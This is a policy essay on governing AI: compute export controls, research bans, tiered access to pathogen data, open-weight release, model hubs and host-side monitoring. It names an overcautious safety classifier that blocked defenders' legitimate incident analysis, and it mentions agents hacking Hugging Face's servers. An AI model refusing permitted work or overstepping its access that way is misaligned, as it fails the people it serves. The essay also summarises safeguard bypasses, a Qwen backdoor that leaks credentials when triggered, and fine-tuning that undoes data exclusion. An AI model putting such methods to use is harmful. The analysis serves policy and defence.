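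The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models. The patterns suggest the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. If the study is right, some developers got round US export controls at the frontier, where the controls should work best.

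Leaky controls can still make large projects slower and more expensive. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, though it doesn't measure how much compute they lost. Tencent's president said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in opposing the rule, but his complaint suggests that rented chips made a difference.

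Under weak decoupling, restricting access to chips still helps in two ways. Fewer developers can reach the frontier, so governments have fewer of them to watch or negotiate with. A rival with fewer chips also can't run as many copies of its models, let them reason for as long or carry out as many experiments. This second effect persists even if the rival's models are as good as anyone's, because it still needs chips to use them on a large scale.

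Export controls could never stop a small group with a few chips. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, roughly one ten-thousandth of what Nvidia sold to China under licence in a single quarter. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it already has. US chip controls may therefore do little to prevent an American criminal from downloading a Chinese model.

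Stricter controls may also encourage developers to find more efficient training methods, which later make the controls less effective. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with compute-efficient methods on H800s, a version of Nvidia's chips made to comply with earlier rules. Nobody knows how much of that work it would have done anyway, since efficient training also saves money for companies with plenty of chips. A game-theoretic study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that very strict controls could also speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry.

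### How much time the controls can buy

Defenders of compute controls can accept most of these limits and reply that a few years of delay may be valuable even if the controls eventually fail. The formula for the fall from a frontier run to eight H100s also gives the length of this delay. If a control reduces a developer's compute by a factor of k, and g is again the yearly fall in the compute required, the delay in years is:

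delay = ln(k) / ln(g)

A tenfold reduction buys about two years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and seven months if g is 60.

The same calculation shows roughly how long the treaty's ban on training could keep a dangerous capability out of reach. Suppose the capability would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. That requirement would have to fall 500-fold before anyone could reach the capability within the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If nobody lowered the limit, this would take 5.7 years at the threefold annual rate, 2.7 years at the tenfold rate and 1.5 years at the sixtyfold rate. It might take longer, because the faster rates partly reflect developers learning from stronger models, which nobody would be training under the treaty.

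Under weak decoupling, controls can usefully delay dangerous capabilities, especially if they keep anyone from building the first dangerous model. The delay is much shorter once a leading developer has built one. Open models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within four to seven months, so keeping a small group from training its own model for another year achieves little if the group can download an equivalent one before then. A delay also has to be long enough to be useful. Seven months might be enough to fix known flaws in important software, but it is very little time to negotiate and build an inspection system.

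Under intermediate decoupling, compute thresholds and treaty verification would lose most of their value. Export controls could still limit how many copies of an AI system a rival runs, which could matter when a task requires many copies, such as attacking or defending thousands of computer networks at once.

Under strong decoupling, these controls would cause almost no delay. The first dangerous training run would already be below the threshold and could take place on a cluster that nobody had to register. Governments might even be less prepared than without the treaty, if its inspections had persuaded them that no such project existed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would fail if a new paradigm needed far less compute. This is one reason they, like Barnett, would restrict research as well as chips.

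## Restricting research and dangerous data

A limit on compute adds a fixed delay before a small group can train a dangerous model, whereas slower research would stretch the entire wait. If restrictions on research cut the yearly fall in required compute from tenfold to threefold, the wait for a group with eight H100s would grow from about four years to nine. If the yearly fall were only 1.5-fold, the wait would be more than 24 years. No one has shown that a ban could slow progress that much, but the potential for longer delays helps explain why people who start by controlling chips end up wanting to control research too. Governments could also withhold data, at least for skills that a model can learn only from scarce examples.

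### What a research ban would cover

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary partly because progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Governments could see steady progress weakening their treaty, but a jump of that size might come with little warning.

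Their draft treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training over many sites or evading the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on applications such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. An international office would divide restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit, and it could move the boundary as AI changed. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Each state would also set up a secure channel for researchers to report prohibited discoveries they made by accident.

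It would be hard to define which research to restrict. Much of the recent gain in efficiency seems to have come from better data, and filtering text is routine work at any company that trains a model. A technique developed for a medical model may also improve a general one. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That would probably end most open work on the prohibited topics, but it would do less to stop a state or a small group determined to continue in secret.

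### Checking that nobody does the research

Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre, so the treaty relies heavily on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate how many there are to watch:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
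| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The American and Chinese governments could regularly interview 5,000 people, but not tens of millions. Their officials would question people who used to do restricted research or now do closely related work, possibly with an observer from the person's own government. They would also track where these people worked and station auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Inspectors could look for illegal discoveries in the code that developers submit for permitted training runs, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had been doing restricted research.

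Whistleblowers would get asylum, protection from retaliation and perhaps money, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting a violation. A state could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours, but the treaty's Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so under the draft's wording either could block an inspection of itself.

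Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In 1994, the United States and other countries set up a centre to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. AI researchers would cost more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. At that salary, 5,000 researchers would cost $1.75 billion a year, which two large governments could easily afford. Senior researchers earn far more, so including them would raise the total.

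These methods work best against large projects. An intelligence service would probably notice if hundreds of well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that developing an alternative kind of AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which is the danger under strong decoupling. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Even governments that complied would have to convince one another that their classified programmes contained no forbidden AI research.

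If AI systems can do most of the research themselves, interviews and employment records will reveal much less. A few people could direct thousands of copies of a model, so a project would need no unusual hiring and would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Since the treaty lets companies keep running existing models, a secret research project might look like ordinary use, even in a monitored data centre. The project would also need chips for experiments, but perhaps not many. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the past innovations that Barnett catalogued.

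### Keeping methods secret

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that AI developers increasingly leave their algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons. It suggests that governments may need to restrict publication of the riskiest insights.

Methods are harder to guard than model weights. A company can keep its weights on a few protected servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, identified 44 ways in which methods could leak. The experts thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties. The most valuable ideas are not necessarily the hardest to steal. For example, an eavesdropper could have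 learned the central idea of the Transformer from a phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The first two are mostly ordinary good security. The third adds formal classification of information, separate networks and programmes to detect disloyal employees. Keeping out the most capable states would require isolated, shielded buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and communication, possibly with government help. Such measures would make research slower and less pleasant. A government that wanted slower progress might accept this, but a company competing with less careful rivals would find it expensive.

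In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He argued that methods needed strong protection years before model weights did. Yet even perfect security would not prevent rediscovery, because a company can't sell a product without revealing that it exists. Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that once one laboratory has achieved something, others know it is possible and put more effort into it. This may be part of the reason several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1.

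AI may make rediscovery faster still. Scientific American reports that two groups of cryptographers, both using the same AI model, submitted papers on the same problem three hours and 18 minutes apart. Neither paper was public when a colleague noticed the overlap. One coincidence doesn't show how often this happens, and researchers often race towards the same result. But if many groups can put the same question to the same model, keeping the answer secret will delay others for less time.

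The compute formula gives a rough limit on how long secrecy can delay other developers. Suppose a company hides a method that cuts compute needs 7.2-fold, as the Transformer did by one estimate. Even if nobody stole or rediscovered the method, other developers' progress would make up the difference in about 1.8 years at the threefold annual rate, or ten months at the tenfold rate. Secrecy could delay them for longer only if the hidden discovery were much larger.

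So far, stolen methods have been most useful to organisations that had the resources to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is of little use to a thief without enough compute, data and engineers. This protection weakens when dangerous capabilities no longer need much compute, because almost anyone could use a recipe that works on eight graphics processors.

Trade secret law helps companies punish theft. In early 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing AI secrets. But as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, American law protects only information that gains value from being secret and that its owner takes reasonable care to guard. The protection ends once others know the information or can readily work it out. The law also doesn't require a company to keep a dangerous method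 secret if it would rather publish or sell it.

Supporters of openness can point to computer security, where the industry also used to defend secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) observes that openness grew anyway and doesn't seem to have crippled the industry. But the comparison is weaker for dangerous training methods, because a software company can repair a flaw after someone reveals it, while no update can make a published training method stop working. Secrecy may also keep governments from learning that dangerous models have become cheap to train. Companies could reduce that risk by reporting such discoveries confidentially.

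### What the legal precedents suggest

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen without access to government files. Scher and colleagues use this "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research, but they note that nobody has settled whether the doctrine is constitutional.

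The best test of the doctrine came in 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*. A magazine planned to print a journalist's article on how the hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article. The Supreme Court never ruled on the doctrine.

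The government had less success restricting encryption. For years, the United States classed encryption software as a munition, so anyone who wanted to publish the source code online needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999, an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 and the court never issued a new ruling. The panel's reasoning would help anyone who challenged a ban on publishing AI code, though it doesn't bind later courts.

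The US government would probably be on firmer legal ground regulating training runs, research grants and its own contractors than stopping people from publishing. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 does let it forbid inventors to disclose or use what they describe in a patent application, and it has done so for hundreds of inventions related to cryptography. But that power wouldn't apply to a researcher who posts a method online without applying for a patent.

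Governments controlled plutonium and enriched uranium as well as nuclear secrets, so someone who read the magazine article still couldn't build a hydrogen bomb. The need for compute is a similar barrier for AI today, but it may not last. Under strong decoupling, a published method would be most of what a malicious group needed, so one leak could undo years of secrecy.

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some especially dangerous experiments. AI companies would find such an agreement harder to keep because better methods could make them so much money. At a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, more than 100 researchers called for controls on data that could help people use AI to develop biological weapons.

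### Tiered access to pathogen data

Biologists now use AI models trained on genetic sequences, protein structures and the results of laboratory experiments. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting the small part of this data that could teach a model to make viruses more dangerous. They sort data into five levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
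|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below: the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive, evade detection or move between species |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
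| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms |

The controls would apply to newly created data and become stricter at each level. For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment instead of downloading anything. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and a model trained on the most hazardous data would stay in that environment. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England's OpenSAFELY system, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such systems have not yet handled large AI training runs.

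Other controls would help catch misuse. Data providers could limit how much each person can download, keep tamper-proof records of access, or plant false entries that would reveal an intruder. They could also hide identifying marks in the data to trace leaks, but these marks don't yet reliably survive editing or laboratory work.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that data can carry access controls and still be easy for researchers to find and reuse. EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, wants the federal government to combine its biological databases behind such controls. It warns that without the controls, the combined records could reveal something about a pathogen that no single database does. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading access to the models themselves and verifying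 who their users are.

Data restrictions would be hardest to manage during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide when an outbreak is significant. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposal to January 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and vaccine developers were using early research on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen into the top two levels, so an expert panel would have had to release it before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

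One remedy would be to keep data on any newly discovered human pathogen open until a panel restricts it. That would avoid delays to vaccines and tests, but would release information about a dangerous new virus before many people were immune to it. No rule avoids both risks, but data controls would still be much less disruptive than a ban on AI research, because they would leave most biology unrestricted and give approved scientists access to the rest.

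### How well the Evo 2 exclusion held

A developer can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the model then did poorly on tests about viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a protein model, also got worse at virus-related tasks when its developers left out viral proteins.

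Excluding the data was much less effective once people trained Evo 2 further. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors fine-tuned it on the kind of data its developers had left out, and its predictions about human viruses improved. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that a little fine-tuning on some viruses also improved predictions about related viruses that were not in the fine-tuning data, and concluded that the filtering was not tamper-resistant.

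These tests mostly measure how well a model predicts genetic sequences. Designing a working virus is much harder, and making one would still take laboratory skill and materials, including synthetic DNA that suppliers can screen. The results therefore show that leaving data out of an open-weight model gives little protection against someone who has the missing data and knows how to train a model, but not that a retrained Evo 2 could help someone make a weapon. Filtering the text used to train general-purpose open models may be easier or harder to undo, since those models learn other kinds of knowledge.

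### Whether the dangerous knowledge is already public

One objection to data controls is that anyone can already download the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and no new rule can recall those copies. Similarly, if AI research were banned, everyone would still have the methods already published for open models.

NTI would focus on the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years to train more powerful models. There may be time to control these. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises part of the National Academies' report, notes that high-quality biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Controls on new data could therefore make it harder to design new pathogens, but they would do little to stop anyone reproducing a known one. NTI considers it an open question how much data the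 controls would have to cover and whether data on human pathogens alone would be enough.

Bloomfield and colleagues think restricting data would also help open models, because developers have less reason to keep a biological model's weights private if malicious users can't get the data they would need to retrain it. This depends on the scarce data being necessary. They assume that a model learns what makes a virus dangerous mainly from experiments on how viruses behave, since genetic sequences alone leave so much unexplained. But they acknowledge that several models already predict some of this behaviour from sequences alone, and that the proposed levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences.

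Data controls, like compute controls, are therefore vulnerable to algorithmic progress. If better methods let models learn from public sequences what they now need restricted experimental data to learn, the restrictions will protect less each year. Nobody has measured how fast this is happening in biology, so data controls have no equivalent of the four-year planning figure for compute.

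## Oversight of release, hosting and use

Most people who misuse a model will use one that somebody else built. Its developer decides whether to publish the weights, a website distributes them, and a cloud company often rents out the chips that run them. Governments can regulate each of these steps, even if training the model took little compute. But such rules do not protect against a group that trains a dangerous model in private and runs it on its own machines.

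| Point of control | Who controls it | What it can stop | How a determined user does without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release decision | The developer and its government | Publication of a new model's weights | Waits for another developer to publish a similar model |
| Model hub | The website's owner | Easy downloads, some tampered files | Gets a copy from another site or person |
| Cloud host | A few large companies and many small ones | Visible misuse on rented chips | Buys hardware or finds a careless host |
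| Identity checks | Model providers and cloud hosts | Access by banned or unknown customers | Uses a false identity or downloads an open model |
| App stores and payment firms | A few large companies | Sale of harmful services to the public | Downloads free weights directly |
| Rules on use | Lawmakers and courts | Misuse by people whom the police can trace | Stays anonymous or works from abroad |

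### The decision to publish

Barring theft, a developer controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights. After that, nobody can recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports. The essay *Responsibility follows control* proposes applying each rule to whoever controls the relevant decision. It would allow blocking a release only when safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

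American officials can test foreign open models but can't stop their release. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. These reports can warn businesses, but they won't deter a criminal looking for a compliant model. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that federal risk review should cover open models as well as closed ones. Its author opposes a ban on open models but would require every developer to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

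The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. An open-weight model with dangerous capabilities that was trained with less compute than that would keep the exemption unless the European Commission designated it as posing systemic risk.

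Much of the decision about open release now lies with Beijing, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on overseas access. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy under which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

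On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists three criteria for a restricted frontier model, any one of which would be enough: at least two trillion parameters, at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, or a place in the top ten of a leaderboard. Exporting such a model would require a licence. The draft would also ban exports of systems that are very good at cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying themselves. The size and compute thresholds would miss a small model with dangerous skills, but the ban would apply however little compute was used to train it. To enforce the ban, officials would have to know what each model can do before its developer publishes it.

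China's proposal to expand export controls is fairly lenient towards open models. It exempts technology already in the public domain and offers automatic licences for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville thinks the key question is whether these licences will be extra paperwork or a new way to control releases. The plan was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But companies must already register planned exports of the listed technologies, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets as a way to gather data before deciding what to license.

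Analysts disagree about whether Chinese developers will keep publishing open models. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, described the draft as a potential shift away from China's longtime support for such models. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* argues that the government is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so.

In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had launched the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their newest models' hacking abilities before release. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company earns more easily from a model that only it can host, but this is the best evidence that a government can influence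 open releases without banning them. Such influence works only while few developers can build the leading open models. If a small group with eight H100s could build one, Beijing could stop it from publishing only if it were in China.

### What a model hub can stop

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most people get them from a hub such as Hugging Face. The hub's owner can scan the model's files for malicious code, remove the model or ban the account that uploaded it. Removal makes a model harder to find, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded more than one billion times.

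Hubs can do more to protect the people who download models than to protect the people those users might attack. Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one its developer published. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model, which then leaked a software project's credentials when triggered. A hospital could use a signature to avoid an altered copy, but this wouldn't stop a criminal who is deliberately looking for one without safeguards.

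Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face brings the main hub under a company that profits when people run models on chips they own. CBS News reports that Nvidia was also among the more than 70 companies that urged policymakers in July not to prohibit open weights. It therefore has good reasons to keep downloads easy. But it also needs American export licences to sell many of its chips abroad, so it might comply quickly if Washington asked it to remove a model, though it would control only one source of copies.

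### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

A company can switch off a model that it hosts, and in June 2026 the American government used that power to withdraw one. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

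Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order was an unpublished letter, and National Law Review found that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

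The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the test on eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the reported capability was still available from other models after the directive.

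*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day, after 19 days offline. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's count, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. This is in effect a check before release, but it depends on a voluntary promise by a developer of closed models.

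The episode made some foreign users wary of relying on American models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Lawfare judged that the lost trust would be difficult to repair and noted that a Japanese laboratory was advertising a model free of export-control risk. These are analysts' expectations rather than counts of customers who switched. But such switching would weaken oversight, because a provider can't monitor a user who moves from its hosted model to a downloaded one. The policy question, raised in R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, is whether restricting one provider controls the capability or only who can get it easily.

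### Where export law can reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them.

The directive against Anthropic shows that an order can take effect on a hosted service within hours. A government can also restrict weights that a developer still holds privately, or the chips that run them. None of these controls can reach a model that is already on thousands of private disks, and lawmakers have largely accepted this. The American export framework of January 2025 covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. China's draft also exempts technology already in the public domain. Such exemptions are realistic for copies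 already in circulation, but they give a developer who dislikes the controls a reason to publish early.

A government could try to license downloads of model weights. According to Just Security, developers would then have to check every downloader's identity, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. A criminal could still get the weights from someone who had passed the check. American courts might also object. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

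Just Security observes that American export rules were written for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a hosted model can generate new technical information on demand for people the provider may not know. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider how they would establish users' nationality. Better identity checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June. They would be less effective against organised evasion, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint suggest. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent, since a dangerous user may be American and most foreign users are harmless.

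### What a host can see

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this because requests to Claude pass through its own systems. For Fable, it also keeps customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

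The disclosure shows that hosted monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not how much it misses, because Anthropic can count only the cases it found. A careful user might also split a project into harmless-looking questions or spread them across several companies, none of which would see the whole project.

This kind of monitoring is impossible when someone runs an open model on private hardware, and the developer can't repair the safeguards in that copy either. The security company Mindgard got round the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in a week and told Moonshot how. Even if Moonshot had fixed the problem, people who had already downloaded the model could have kept using the old version. By contrast, Anthropic's new classifier protected Fable for every customer at once. The EU AI Act's code of practice requires developers to monitor their models after release, but they can't monitor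 copies they don't run.

Running a model locally hides the preparation of an attack more than the attack itself. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Investigators can examine a hacked network for evidence and sometimes limit the damage. But if someone used a local model to help make a pathogen, the first outside sign might be an outbreak.

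Many people evidently prefer paying a host to running a large open model themselves. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act on misuse. This applies to open models too, if the customer uses a host and the host checks for misuse.

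Monitoring can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's staff tried to reverse-engineer the attack with Claude. Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open models instead. A stricter classifier would catch more criminals, but it would also push more security researchers towards models that nobody monitors.

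### Capability added after training

Inspecting a model before release can miss capabilities that users add later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements non-model gains and divide them by source:

- **Inference gain** comes from using more compute for each answer. One such technique let a Qwen model with four billion parameters perform on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
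- **Systems gain** comes from tools, instructions, narrow fine-tuning and software that coordinates several copies of a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from things that the developer doesn't have, such as classified information or data on enhanced pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute.

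These gains take little computing power compared with training a frontier model, and people can copy the instructions for a successful system as freely as any other software. A developer's test before release therefore gives only a lower bound on what others may achieve. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, then retest released models as new techniques appear. If retesting an open-weight model gives worrying results, people can issue warnings and improve defences, but they can't recall the model.

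Some capability gains leave traces that a cloud host can detect. If a customer needs thousands of long attempts to find software flaws, for example, their chip use may jump. This is weak evidence on its own, since a film studio or research group may show the same jump. Content classifiers also make mistakes, and knowing who a customer is doesn't show what they are doing. Goemans and colleagues argue that these weak signals are most useful together. A worrying classifier result and a sudden rise in compute could justify inspecting a few raw logs, unless the activity fits a verified customer's legitimate work.

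An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose ten of a host's one million customers are trying to do serious harm. A classifier flags nine of the ten and 1% of everyone else. Six in ten misusers and 2% of the others also show a jump in compute use. Identity checks then clear 95% of the ordinary customers still under suspicion, but wrongly clear one misuser in ten.

| Signals required for an inspection | Misusers flagged | Ordinary customers flagged |
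|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 9 | 10,000 |
| Classifier and jump in compute | About 5 | 200 |
| Both, with no verified legitimate purpose | About 5 | 10 |

Staff could properly investigate 15 accounts but hardly 10,000. However, half of the misusers would escape detection. The calculation is also too favourable because it assumes that the signals are independent. Legitimate security researchers both ask alarming questions and use a lot of compute, so a real host would flag more of them than the calculation suggests.

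Goemans and colleagues admit that nobody has studied in depth whether monitoring by cloud companies is feasible. Critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Without new privacy-protecting technology, a host can see little of what a customer does on rented chips, and even with it, large-scale monitoring may still be unlawful or too expensive. Harmful work may also use too little compute to stand out, especially as models become more efficient.

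Goemans and colleagues argue that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the best results still need the best model. This is their reply to the possible objection that the base model still limits what a system can do, since most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Most of these researchers work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company has an interest in how governments divide responsibility between developers, customers and cloud hosts. Even so, they want these controls to complement testing by developers, not replace it.

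### Lessons from piracy and malware

App stores and payment firms matter most when someone sells a harmful service to the public. An app that makes fake intimate images needs a convenient way to reach customers and a way to get paid. Apple or Google can remove the app, and a card company can refuse the payments. The seller may move to a website and accept cryptocurrency, but will probably lose customers who wanted something easy. Someone who downloads free model weights for private use needs neither an app store nor a payment firm.

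Intermediaries have had similar results with pirated films and malware. Search engines hide links to pirated films, hosting companies delete files, and payment firms cut off sellers. In 2012, American authorities closed Megaupload, one of the largest file-sharing sites. These measures can make piracy less convenient and less profitable, but determined people can still find pirated films. Antivirus companies and hosts block a great deal of malware, but it still circulates.

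Controls on common crimes are useful even if they only partly work. If fewer people can easily run a fraud service, for example, fewer people lose money. A government can't judge controls on biological weapons in the same way, because one group with one working copy of a dangerous model may cause a catastrophe. Intermediaries such as antivirus companies also have an advantage over AI developers who want to copy their methods, because they can recognise many malicious programs by their code, while a dangerous model may be the same file that thousands of businesses use legitimately.

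Rules on use avoid that difficulty because they prohibit what people do with a model rather than the model itself. A law against fraud applies whether the fraudster used Claude, a downloaded Qwen model or no AI at all. It can deter people who expect to be caught, and it gives companies that deploy AI a reason to check what their systems do. But police usually enforce such laws after the harm has occurred. That is often tolerable for fraud, because a court can punish the offender and sometimes return the money, but a court cannot undo an epidemic.

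## Making the safest open models the most capable ones

Rules on release bind only developers that a government can reach, and another developer may publish a similar model anyway. People will download free models, so the displacement strategy is to give them a better one. Most people presumably choose the open model that does the most for its price. If that model is also safe, it should displace riskier models without a ban.

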